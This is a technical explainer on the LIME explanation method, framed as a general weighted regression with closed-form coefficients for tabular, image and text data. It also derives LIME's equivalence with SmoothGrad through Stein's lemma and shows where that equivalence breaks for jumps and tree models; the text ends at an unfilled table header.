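# LIME as a general regression: how perturbations, loss and regulariser define a local explanation

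## What is a LIME explanation, and which parts of it can be changed?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for the common case of a classifier whose workings are too complicated to read, such as a neural network with millions of parameters or a thousand decision trees voting together. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the alterations. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it only runs the model, without inspecting its workings, and so applies to any kind of model.

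An example from the original LIME paper shows how such an explanation can be useful. A classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

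We write f for the model and x for the input. The simple formula is called the surrogate, and here it is always linear, with a constant and one coefficient per feature. Ribeiro and colleagues want the surrogate to have local fidelity, meaning that it should predict f well near x, though it may be badly wrong far from x.

### One image, step by step

*What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure for images in enough detail to trace each number. In its opening example, x is a photograph and f(x) is the probability that InceptionV3, a neural network that classifies images, assigns to "lion".

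LIME first cuts the image into segments, which are contiguous patches of similar colour usually called super-pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and finds regions where these points are dense. One image in the paper splits into 72 segments, which replace the individual pixels as the features.

LIME then draws random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask is a list of 72 zeros and ones, one for each segment, in which 1 keeps the segment and 0 removes it. LIME chooses each value independently, with equal probability. There are 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible masks, so the sample covers almost none of them.

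The network cannot accept a picture with holes in it, so something has to stand in for each removed segment. This is the reference value. The default is the segment's own average colour, and the user can ask for one fixed colour such as black. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, list a blurred copy of the segment as another common choice. If zⱼ is the mask's entry for segment j, each pixel in that segment takes the value

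zⱼ · (original pixel) + (1 − zⱼ) · (reference pixel).

This rebuilding step turns 72 numbers back into a full image. How much removing a patch changes the image depends on the reference value. Average colour barely alters a patch of clear sky, while black alters it drastically. The reverse happens with a black object. Tan and colleagues note that a black reference can leave important black pixels without any credit, because replacing them with black changes nothing.

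LIME then runs f on the 1,000 rebuilt images and records the lion probability for each. This step takes most of the time. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network, while explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop.

The weight function makes rebuilt images count for more the more closely they resemble the original. By default it uses the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask, which reduces to D = 1 − √(share of segments kept), and sets the weight to exp(−D²/2τ²), with a kernel width τ of 0.25. With 72 segments, a mask that removes one segment gets a weight of 0.9996, and one that removes half of them gets 0.50. Masks drawn by fair coin flips almost never remove only one segment. About 95% of them keep between 28 and 44 segments and get weights between 0.32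 and 0.68, so the default weighting favours images close to the original less strongly than the word "local" suggests.

The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance it is used with. Tan and colleagues write LIME's weight as exp(−removed/τ²), where "removed" is the number of removed segments. With τ = 0.25, this formula gives a mask with one removed segment a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or roughly one ten-millionth. Interpreting a result reported at width 0.25 therefore requires knowing which formula was used.

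Finally, LIME fits the surrogate to the masks and the recorded outputs, using a weighted ridge regression with a constant term. Each segment's coefficient is the amount by which the surrogate's predicted lion probability rises when that segment is kept rather than replaced. The usual display highlights the segments with the five largest positive coefficients. It can also mark segments with negative coefficients, which lower the predicted probability.

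### What the regression does

Linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared gaps between predicted and recorded outputs. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared gap by a weight, so errors count more where the weights are large. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which pulls all of them towards zero. The lasso penalises their absolute values instead, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, so the model uses fewer features.

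For example, suppose an image has only two segments, A and B, and f outputs 0.9 with both present, 0.6 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.1 with neither. The best linear fit to these four masks, each used once with equal weight and no penalty, has a constant of 0.05 and coefficients of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. It misses every output by 0.05 because the two segments together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear surrogate has no term for this interaction.

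With LIME's default weights, the mask that removes both segments gets a weight of about 0.0003, so it has almost no effect on the fit. The surrogate passes almost exactly through the other three points, and the coefficients become 0.7 and 0.3, even though f has not changed. If the weights are equal again but the surrogate has no constant term, it must predict zero when both segments are removed, and the coefficients are 0.63 and 0.23.

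Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 on the coefficients, equal weights and an unpenalised constant halves the original coefficients to 0.3 and 0.1, because four samples are too few to outweigh the penalty. With 1,000 samples spread evenly over the same four masks, A's coefficient returns to 0.598. Garreau and Mardaoui rely on the same effect when they set the penalty to zero in their analysis, since the squared gaps are summed over 1,000 samples and the penalty over only about 100 coefficients.

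The gradient of f at x is the list of slopes of f, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes by a tiny amount. LIME doesn't compute the gradient. Its regression coefficients are also slopes, but LIME measures them across large changes, such as the removal of a whole segment. Much of the theory of LIME is about how these two kinds of slope are related.

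### The general objective

Every step above contained a choice, and one formula holds all of them. In nearly the form that Tan and colleagues give it, the explanation is the list of coefficients w that minimises

E[ π(z) · ℓ( f(h(z)), g(z) ) ] + λR(w), with z drawn from P.

The perturbation z is the feature vector that the surrogate g takes as input; in image LIME it is a mask. The surrogate is g(z) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where w₀ is the intercept. Perturbations are drawn from the distribution P, and E is the average over P. The rebuilding step h turns z into an input for the model f. The loss ℓ measures how far g(z) is from the model's output, and π is the weight function. The regulariser λR(w) is a penalty on w with strength λ.

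For image LIME, P is the set of fair coin tosses, h fills in average colours, π is the exponential of the cosine distance, ℓ is the squared difference and R(w) is the sum of squared coefficients. The software minimises a sum over n samples, whereas the formula uses an average, so λ is the software's penalty setting divided by n. For example, a setting of 1 with 1,000 samples gives λ = 0.001.

The choice of features comes before the formula and limits what any explanation can express, however well the regression fits. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent image segments cannot explain that prediction, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

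Software lets users change most of these parts. The LIME package's documentation lists arguments for the segmentation algorithm, replacement colour, distance, kernel width, number of samples and regression method. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch models, allows more customisation through a general LIME class that accepts separate user-written functions for sampling, rebuilding and weighting, and any surrogate it can fit. Captum's defaults differ from the LIME package's, and neither set matches the 2016 paper.

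| Part | Ribeiro and colleagues, images | LIME package, images | Captum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | segments from any standard algorithm | quickshift segments | groups that the user supplies, or else single input values |
| Distribution P | random number of segments to draw, then random segments | a fair coin per segment | a fair coin per feature |
| Reference value | grey | average colour of the segment | zero |
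| Weight | exponential in the straight-line distance | exponential in the cosine distance, width 0.25 | exponential in the cosine distance, width 1.0 |
| Regulariser | lasso picks K features, then plain least squares | ridge, penalty 1 | lasso, penalty 1 |

The sampling methods in the second row produce very different masks. Choosing the number of segments to draw uniformly at random regularly produces masks that keep nearly the whole image, while flipping a fair coin for each of 72 segments almost never does. Sample sizes also differ, since Captum draws 25 perturbations by default and the package draws 1,000. Two people who report "the LIME explanation" of the same prediction may therefore have solved quite different regressions.

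For tabular data, the package changes nearly all of these choices again. It sorts each numerical column into quartiles, draws 5,000 samples, and uses Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. By default it centres the sampling on the average of the training data rather than on x, so only the weights can make the default explanation local. An optional setting centres the sampling on x instead.

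### How the formula became general

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had already defined an explanation in general terms, as the surrogate that minimises the sum of its unfaithfulness near x and its complexity. The surrogate could be a decision tree or a rule list as well as a linear formula. For their experiments they chose sparse linear surrogates, with a complexity term that is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that. Solving this exactly is intractable, so they used the lasso to choose K features and then refitted those by least squares. In their image example K was 10. Although their definition allowed different types of surrogate, the surrogate's inputs were always zeros and ones.

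Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, dropped that restriction for continuous data. Their variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to x itself, weights all samples equally, uses no regulariser and fits a linear surrogate to the noisy inputs. They argue that equal weights suffice because the noise already keeps the samples near x. They report the coefficients without the intercept, and say this loses nothing because one can centre the data first. They made these simplifications to compare LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of x.

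A year later, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) brought eight explanation methods under one definition, local function approximation. Under this definition, a method chooses the surrogate with the smallest expected loss over some distribution of perturbations around x. The definition has no regulariser and no separate weight function, so LIME's weights go into the distribution. It requires that the loss reach zero only if the surrogate equals f on every perturbation. Han and colleagues also recommend splitting the perturbations into training, validation and test sets, as in ordinary machine learning, because a surrogate can overfit a small sample. They know of no LIME implementation that does this.

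Their strictest requirement is that f and the surrogate take the same kind of input. By their account, fitting a surrogate that takes 72 zeros and ones to an f that takes pixel values is not true function approximation. To make LIME meet this requirement, they multiply the input by the mask and use the product as the surrogate's input. This changes the units of the explanation. If the reference value is zero and feature j has the value xⱼ, the two surrogates agree when the coefficient on the mask equals xⱼ times the coefficient on the input. The mask coefficient is the feature's total contribution and the input coefficient is its contribution per unit, so they can rank the same features differently.

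The GLIME framework of Tan and colleagues does not require the surrogate and f to share an input space. A perturbation can be a mask, a noisy copy of the raw input or a point in a learned feature space, provided that a rebuilding step can turn it into an input for f. The framework keeps the weight function and the regulariser as explicit parts, and it covers LIME together with five earlier methods. It is a more natural description of image LIME as people use it, with segments and average colours, than the framework of Han and colleagues. However, the shared input space of Han and colleagues makes it possible to ask whether the surrogate recovers f exactly when f is linear. That question has no clear meaning if the two functions take different inputs.

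GLIME is easy to confuse with G–LIME (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an unrelated method that makes LIME more stable by pulling each local explanation towards a global one computed from a whole dataset. A tutorial for the software library InterpretDL spells G–LIME as "GLIME", so a search for either name turns up both methods.

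## What does the regression compute when the sample is unlimited?

With 1,000 samples, LIME's coefficients depend partly on which masks are drawn, so another 1,000 masks would give somewhat different coefficients. As the sample grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values, called the population explanation. These values depend on f, x and the choices in the general objective, but not on the random seed. For squared error without a regulariser, they have an exact formula.

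### The normal equations

Start with equal weights and no intercept. The regression minimises E[(f − wᵀz)²], where f is short for f(h(z)) and wᵀz is the sum of the products wⱼzⱼ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, so E[zⱼ(f − wᵀz)] = 0 for every feature j. Together these d conditions are called the normal equations:

E[zzᵀ] w = E[z f], and therefore w = E[zzᵀ]⁻¹ E[z f].

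The matrix E[zzᵀ] holds the second moments of z, the averages of the products zⱼzₖ. For masks, entry (j, k) is the probability that a mask keeps both j and k.

A free intercept w₀ adds one more condition, E[f − w₀ − wᵀz] = 0, which gives w₀ = E[f] − wᵀE[z]. Substituting this into the other equations subtracts the means from z and f, and the second moments become covariances:

w = Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, f).

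Here Cov(z, f) measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output, and the inverse of Cov(z) corrects for features that vary with each other. Agarwal and colleagues derive this formula for C-LIME, where Cov(z) is the covariance of the Gaussian noise. The inverse exists only if no feature is constant or an exact linear combination of the others. For example, if two segments were always masked together, the regression could not separate their effects even with unlimited data.

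When the features are independent, Cov(z) has zeros off its diagonal, and each coefficient is just Cov(zⱼ, f) divided by the variance of zⱼ. For a mask, this simplifies to

wⱼ = E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f | zⱼ = 0],

the average output with the feature kept minus the average output with it replaced. In the earlier example with two segments, the average output is 0.75 with A and 0.15 without it, which gives A's coefficient of 0.6.

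The formula is linear in f, since f appears only inside Cov(z, f). The explanation of a sum of models is therefore the sum of their explanations, and the explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' explanations. Linearity also limits how much a small change to the model can change the explanation. For tabular data, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a bound on the distance between two models' lists of coefficients. With ten columns, four bins per column and the package's default kernel width, the bound is about 14 times the largest difference between the models' outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the lists of coefficients are at most about 0.14 apart.

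The regression also recovers a linear model exactly. If f(h(z)) = a + bᵀz, then Cov(z, f) = Cov(z)b, so w = b for any distribution with an invertible covariance. However, f has to be linear in the perturbation z, and a model can be linear in its own inputs without being linear in the presence of words or in whether a number stays inside its quartile.

### Why the intercept matters

If a model outputs the same number c for every input, no feature has any effect. A regression with a free intercept then gives every feature a coefficient of 0, because the covariance between a constant and any feature is 0.

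Without an intercept, the surrogate can only reach c by giving credit to the features. Suppose that P keeps each of d features independently with probability p. The second-moment matrix then has p on its diagonal and p² elsewhere, and every entry of E[zf] is pc. By symmetry all the coefficients equal some number v, and the normal equations reduce to pv + (d − 1)p²v = pc. Hence

v = c / (1 + (d − 1)p).

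With four features and p = 1/2, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.4c. At x, where all four are present, the surrogate predicts 1.6c, so both its prediction and the causes it implies are wrong. With 72 segments, each coefficient falls to 0.027c, but their sum rises to almost 2c.

The same calculation applies to any model. The fit with an intercept splits f into w₀, the linear part wᵀz and an error that is uncorrelated with every feature. A surrogate without an intercept spreads w₀ over the features as it spread c, which adds w₀ / (1 + (d − 1)p) to every coefficient. In the two-segment example w₀ is 0.05, so each coefficient increases by 0.05/1.5 = 0.033, which accounts for the slightly larger coefficients found there without a constant. Because the increase is the same for every feature, their order from most positive to most negative stays the same. Their ranking by absolute value may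 change, however, and so may their signs, which can make a segment that slightly lowers the predicted probability appear to raise it.

Tan and colleagues write the surrogate in their LIME objective as wᵀz, without an intercept. Read literally, their formula gives nonzero coefficients even when the model being explained is constant. The released LIME code does fit an intercept. Garreau and von Luxburg, whose analysis follows the code as it stood in April 2022, include the intercept as a column of ones and derive a formula for it. Results about LIME's formula without an intercept therefore need to be corrected for the intercept before they apply to the software.

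Leaving out the intercept is harmless when every feature has mean zero, because second moments and covariances are then the same. This condition holds when Tan and colleagues use Gaussian noise itself as the perturbation, and when Agarwal and colleagues drop the intercept after centring the data. However, the sketch of Agarwal and colleagues' convergence proof uses second moments of the noisy inputs, whose mean is x. Without an intercept, this would give a constant model with output c the coefficients cx / (σ² + ‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the length of x, instead of zero. The expression becomes correct if the input vector also contains a constant entry, which fits their statement that the full proofs include the intercept.

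### Moving the weights into the distribution

The formulas so far assume equal weights. LIME's weight function requires no new theory, because a weighted regression is an ordinary regression on a different distribution. Let Z = E[π(z)] be the mean weight under P, and define a new distribution

P̃(z) = π(z)P(z) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For any loss ℓ, the weighted average under P equals Z times the plain average under P̃, since both add up π(z)P(z)ℓ over all perturbations. The general objective therefore becomes

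Z · ( E[ℓ] + (λ/Z) R(w) ), with z drawn from P̃.

Dividing the objective by the positive constant Z doesn't change where its minimum is, and it gives an unweighted regression on P̃ with λ replaced by λ/Z. This regression has exactly the same population explanation as the weighted one if there is no regulariser. When a regulariser is used, small weights make the effective penalty λ/Z larger than λ.

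Tan and colleagues make this argument for GLIME. Their text gives the correct normaliser, but the equation that follows defines Z as the average of π(z)P(z) under P, which counts P twice. For fair coin flips over 72 segments, this would make Z too small by a factor of 2⁷².

Changing the distribution can make independent features dependent. With the default image weights, the two-segment example has a mean weight of 0.502. P̃ gives probability 0.498 to the mask that keeps both segments, 0.251 to each mask that keeps one, and only 0.0002 to the mask that keeps neither. B is therefore almost certainly present when A is missing, and the correlation between them is −0.33. The average output with A minus the average without A is now 0.60, but A's coefficient is 0.70. The difference understates A's effect because B's contribution partly makes up for A's absence, and the inverse covariance matrix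 corrects for this.

The problem does not arise when the weight is a product with one factor per feature, as in the version of LIME's weight that Tan and colleagues use, exp(−removed/τ²). Masks drawn from the resulting P̃ still keep or remove each feature independently, but they keep each one more often. LIME's weights for tabular data are also a product of this kind, while its weights for images and text are not. This accounts for much of the difference between the closed forms that follow.

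### Tabular data

Let B be the number of bins per column, so that the default quartiles are the case B = 4. Tabular LIME chooses a bin at random for each column, draws a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian, and sets zⱼ = 1 if the value lies in the same bin as x's. If m columns land outside x's bins, the weight is exp(−m/2τ²). Garreau and von Luxburg show that without a regulariser the coefficient approaches

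wⱼ = c⁻ᵈ · ( B²c² E[πzⱼf] − Bc E[πf] ) / (Bc − 1), where c = 1/B + (1 − 1/B) exp(−1/2τ²).

The mean weight Z is cᵈ, and 1/(Bc) is the probability under P̃ that a column stays in x's bin. Substituting these turns the expression into the earlier difference, which is, under P̃, the average output when column j stays in x's bin minus the average output when it leaves.

This formula depends on x only through its bins. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same population explanation even if f gives them different predictions, and an input that crosses a bin boundary can get a very different one. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a model trained on a wine dataset. They moved the input within its bins, and the coefficients did not change apart from sampling noise.

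For a linear model with slope aⱼ on column j, the coefficient is

wⱼ = aⱼ · (mean of column j in x's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

The kernel width cancels out of the coefficient because all the bins that don't contain x receive the same weight, but the coefficient still depends on the number of bins. If a column is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and x is just above zero, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and a slope of 1 gets a coefficient of 3.3. With five bins, x falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison with ten columns, and switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

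### A kernel width that hides a feature

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had first analysed a slightly different version of tabular LIME, in which the kernel width itself can hide a feature of a linear model. In that version, a sample's weight depends on its actual distance from x rather than on the number of changed bins, and each column follows a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. Weighting the samples multiplies that Gaussian by a Gaussian kernel of width τ around x, which gives another Gaussian with mean (τ²μ + s²x) / (τ² + s²). This mean stays near μ when the kernel is wide and moves towards x as the kernel narrows.

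The coefficient is again the slope times the mean inside x's bin minus the mean outside it. These two means are equal when the new Gaussian is centred exactly on the bin's midpoint M. Solving for the width gives

τ² = s² (x − M) / (M − μ).

A positive solution exists whenever M lies between μ and x. For example, if μ = 0 and s = 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674 and its midpoint is 0.337. If x = 0.5, a width of 0.69 removes the feature from the explanation, whatever its slope.

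In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. At width 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At width 0.53, only the coefficient of x₂ vanished. The eight unused features correctly got coefficients near zero at both widths, so a user could not have distinguished x₂ from them in the second result.

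The released code's bin-counting weights rule this out for linear models, but not for others. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, trained on the wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied, so it was zero at some width. They recommend large widths partly for this reason.

They also state that all coefficients tend to zero as the width shrinks, but this does not follow from their formula. In that limit, P̃ concentrates on samples in which at most one column has left its bin, so the coefficient for column j approaches the effect of moving that column alone, which is generally not zero. Their result for linear models does not depend on the width. Their experiments do show coefficients near zero at very small widths, but those experiments used the default ridge penalty, which dominates once the weights are tiny.

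The papers also give different default widths. *Explaining the Explainer* gives 0.75d and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives √(0.75d), while the package uses 0.75√d. With ten columns, these are 7.5, 2.7 and 2.4.

### Images

For images, the cosine-based weights make the segments dependent, so a coefficient also involves the other segments. Garreau and Mardaoui obtain

wⱼ = ( s₁E[πf] + s₂E[πzⱼf] + s₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E[πzₖf] ) / C.

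Let α₀ be the mean weight, α₁ the average of πz₁ and α₂ the average of πz₁z₂. By symmetry it doesn't matter which segments these refer to. The constants are then

- s₁ = −α₁
- s₂ = ((d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁) / (α₁ − α₂)
- s₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂)
- C = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁.

They depend only on the number of segments and the kernel width, and come from inverting the second-moment matrix by hand. The numerator of s₃ is proportional to the negative of the covariance between two segments under P̃. If the weights left the segments uncorrelated, s₃ would be zero and the other segments would not affect the coefficient. This happens as the kernel becomes very wide, and the coefficient returns to the difference between the averages with and without segment j.

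A model that is linear in the pixels is also linear in the mask, because the rebuilding step only mixes each pixel with its reference value. The regression therefore recovers this linear function exactly, at any kernel width. If the model multiplies pixel u by aᵤ, the coefficient of segment j is the sum of aᵤ · (original pixel − reference pixel) over its pixels. This sum is zero for a black segment with a black reference, however large the weights aᵤ are. The default reference, which is the segment's average colour, can also hide a segment's influence. If the model responds only to the segment's average brightness, replacing the segment with its average colour leaves the output unchanged, so the coefficient is zero in every image.

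Garreau and Mardaoui also study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the image contains the shape, the shape spans K segments and the reference is black, removing any of those segments changes the output to 0. With a wide kernel, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᴷ⁻¹, the chance that a random mask keeps the other K − 1. All other segments get about zero. Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly between the relevant segments, which is accurate for two segments at 1/2 each. With more segments, the total shrinks. Five segments get 1/16 each, or 0.31 together, and ten get 0.002 each, even though the prediction depends completely on every one of them. If the shape extends even a few pixels into one more segment, the coefficients halve.

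### Text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, find the same formula for text, with different values of α₀, α₁ and α₂. Text LIME first draws the number of distinct words to delete, uniformly from 1 to d, and then chooses which ones. The presence of one word in a sample therefore depends on the presence of the others, even before any weighting. A sample that keeps one word probably has few deletions, so it probably keeps any other given word too. In a long document, the correlation between the presence of any two words is about 1/3.

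With a wide kernel and many words, the coefficient of word j is about three times the difference between the average output when word j is present and the mean of the corresponding averages for all the words. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0, as exact recovery requires.

Linear text models are harder to analyse because many of them take TF-IDF values as input. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The usual version also rescales each document's vector of values to a fixed length, so deleting one word raises the values of all the others. A model that is linear in TF-IDF is therefore not linear in the mask. For such a model, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's model coefficient and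 its TF-IDF value, so LIME ranks the words correctly but overstates their contributions by a constant factor.

They derived 1.36 for an infinitely wide kernel and were surprised that it matched 100 runs at the default width. The match appears to come from two errors that offset each other. Their values for the rescaling factor are what one gets by inserting the average share of deleted words instead of averaging the factor itself, which makes the result too low. Assuming an infinitely wide kernel makes it too high for the default width. For a long document whose words all carry equal weight, the exact average is 1.6 with an infinitely wide kernel and about 1.3 at the default width of 0.25.

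Outside these simple models, the kernel width can change whether a word's coefficient in a text explanation is positive or negative. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the width. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so at some width in between the word seems to have no influence. The default of 0.25 is not far above that range, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

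## When is the explanation the same as SmoothGrad?

The formula w = Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, f) also applies when z is a noisy copy of the input instead of a mask, as in C-LIME. If the noise is Gaussian, the coefficients equal the average gradient of f over the noisy copies. This average is SmoothGrad, an explanation method from 2017. Plain gradients often highlight random features because the slope of a neural network can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad was designed to reduce these fluctuations by averaging the gradients over neighbouring inputs.

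SmoothGrad needs the model's gradient at every noisy copy of the input, while C-LIME needs only the model's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods nevertheless give the same explanation in the limit of infinitely many samples.

### The theorem and its proof

Draw z from N(x, Σ), the Gaussian distribution with mean x and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Fit a linear surrogate by squared error, with equal weights, a free intercept and no regulariser. The theorem states that

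w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, f(z)) = E[∇f(z)],

where ∇f is the gradient of f. The equality on the left is the formula from the normal equations, with Cov(z) = Σ. The equality on the right is Stein's lemma, which relates a covariance under Gaussian noise to an average derivative.

In one dimension, Stein's lemma states that E[(z − x) f(z)] = σ² E[f′(z)], and integration by parts proves it. Let φ be the density of N(x, σ²). Differentiating the density gives

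φ′(t) = −(t − x) φ(t) / σ²,

so we can replace (t − x) φ(t) by −σ² φ′(t):

E[(z − x) f(z)] = ∫ (t − x) φ(t) f(t) dt = −σ² ∫ φ′(t) f(t) dt = σ² ∫ φ(t) f′(t) dt.

The last step moves the derivative from φ to f and leaves a boundary term φ(t) f(t), which vanishes at both ends if the average of |f′(z)| is finite. Since z − x has mean zero, the left side is the covariance of z and f(z), and dividing it by σ² gives the regression slope.

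With several features and independent noise of equal variance, we can apply the same argument to each feature while holding the others fixed, then average over the others. For any other covariance matrix Σ, we can factor Σ as LLᵀ and write z = x + Lu, where the entries of u are independent standard Gaussians. As a function of u, the model has gradient Lᵀ∇f, so Stein's lemma gives E[u f] = Lᵀ E[∇f]. Multiplying both sides by L gives Cov(z, f) = Σ E[∇f], so the regression coefficients Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, f) equal E[∇f].

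Tan and colleagues prove the same result for a surrogate without an intercept, with the mean-zero noise z − x as the perturbation. Han and colleagues instead derive SmoothGrad as the linear surrogate that minimises the gradient-matching loss.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Averaging f over the noise gives a smoothed model, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε is the noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of this smoothed model. The C-LIME coefficients therefore describe the smoothed model at x, and the noise level determines how much f is smoothed.

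The surrogate's prediction at x is also the smoothed value f_σ(x), which can differ from f(x). For example, if f(t) = t² and x = 0, the surrogate is a flat line at height σ², although f(0) = 0.

The equivalence covers only signed gradients. Some uses of SmoothGrad average the absolute value of each derivative, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For t² at zero, positive and negative slopes cancel, so the signed average and the C-LIME coefficient are both 0, while the average absolute slope is 1.6σ.

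Blurring can also reveal a feature that the plain gradient misses. Suppose f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ᵗ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 around t = 0, and the input is t = 2. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.0002. With σ = 1, some noisy copies of the input fall on the steep part, so the average slope is about 0.06.

For some models, smoothing changes only the scale of the explanation. If f applies a smooth curve to a weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression does, its gradient is always a multiple of the weights. The C-LIME coefficients are then proportional to the weights and rank the features in the same order at every input. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Garreau and von Luxburg's result for tabular LIME, in which each feature has its own multiplier.

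With a Gaussian weight function, the regression still returns SmoothGrad, but at a lower noise level. If the noise level is σ and the weights are exp(−‖z − x‖²/2τ²), multiplying the sampling density by the weights and normalising gives another Gaussian centred at x, with variance σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²). When σ and τ are both 1, the noise level falls to 0.71. A ridge penalty, however, shrinks the coefficients, so they no longer equal the average gradient.

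### When the noise becomes very small

As σ approaches zero, the explanation approaches the plain gradient of f at x, provided that f is differentiable there. Tan and colleagues include this limit in their result. It follows directly from the regression formula. Write the noise as σu, with u standard Gaussian. Since u has mean zero, subtracting f(x) from the output leaves the coefficients unchanged:

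w = E[ u · ( f(x + σu) − f(x) ) / σ ].

As σ approaches 0, the fraction approaches uᵀ∇f(x), the slope of f in the direction u. The coefficients therefore approach E[uuᵀ] ∇f(x), which is ∇f(x) because E[uuᵀ] is the identity matrix. Taking the limit inside the average requires that f not grow too fast far from x. Any bounded output, such as a probability, meets this condition.

For f(t) = t³, the average gradient is 3x² + 3σ². It exceeds the plain gradient by 3σ², so halving the noise level σ divides the difference by four.

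At a kink, the coefficients can have a limit even though f has no gradient there. The ReLU function max(0, t), common in neural networks, has slope 0 for t < 0 and slope 1 for t > 0. At t = 0, its C-LIME coefficient is 1/2 for every σ.

### Jumps and tree models

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function f. Their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite average size. These conditions are too weak, because a step function meets them and the lemma fails for it.

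Let f(t) be 1 when t is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and let x = 0. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, which a noisy copy of x hits with probability 0, so SmoothGrad returns 0. The covariance between the noise z and f(z) is E[z f(z)] = σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives a regression slope of about 0.40/σ. The two methods therefore disagree at every noise level, and the gap grows without limit as σ shrinks.

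The proof breaks down at the integration by parts. A jump of height J at the point c leaves an extra boundary term, so the correct formula in one dimension is

w = E[f′(z)] + Σₖ Jₖ φ(cₖ).

Each jump adds its height times the probability density of the noisy copies at that point. To rule out these terms in one dimension, the theorem only has to assume that f is absolutely continuous on every bounded interval, which means that the change in f between any two points equals the integral of its derivative. With several features, the same must hold along lines parallel to the axes. Networks built from ReLU, sigmoid or similar continuous functions satisfy this condition.

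Even when f has jumps, the regression coefficients still equal the gradient of the smoothed model. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) proves that f_σ is differentiable, with gradient E[f(z)(z − x)]/σ², whenever f(z) has a finite second moment. The proof differentiates the Gaussian density rather than f, so f does not need to be continuous. For the step function, however, SmoothGrad does not equal the gradient of the smoothed model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* requires f to be locally integrable with a gradient of at most polynomial growth. The step function meets that condition if "gradient" means the ordinary derivative wherever it exists.

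The difference between SmoothGrad and C-LIME matters most for tree models. A decision tree's output is constant within each region of its inputs and changes abruptly at the boundaries, and random forests and boosted trees add up many such functions. SmoothGrad therefore gives every feature a score of 0, whatever the model has learned, while C-LIME gives nonzero coefficients.

Suppose a tree outputs 0.9 for incomes above 50 (in thousands) and 0.2 for lower ones, and the applicant earns 52. With σ = 5, the coefficient is 0.052 per thousand of income. With σ = 2 it rises to 0.085, and with σ = 0.5 it falls to 0.0002, because almost no noisy copies cross the boundary. The tree's slope at 52 is exactly zero in all three cases.

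### Noise that is not Gaussian

Stein's lemma relies on the derivative of the Gaussian density being −z/σ² times the density. With other noise, the regression slope and the average gradient can differ even for a smooth function. For f(t) = t³ at x = 0, the regression slope is E[z⁴]/E[z²] and the average gradient is 3E[z²]. Noise distributions with the same variance σ² therefore give the same average gradient, but their regression slopes differ if their fourth moments E[z⁴] differ.

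| Noise | Average gradient | Regression slope | Regression's weight on f′(t), relative to plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
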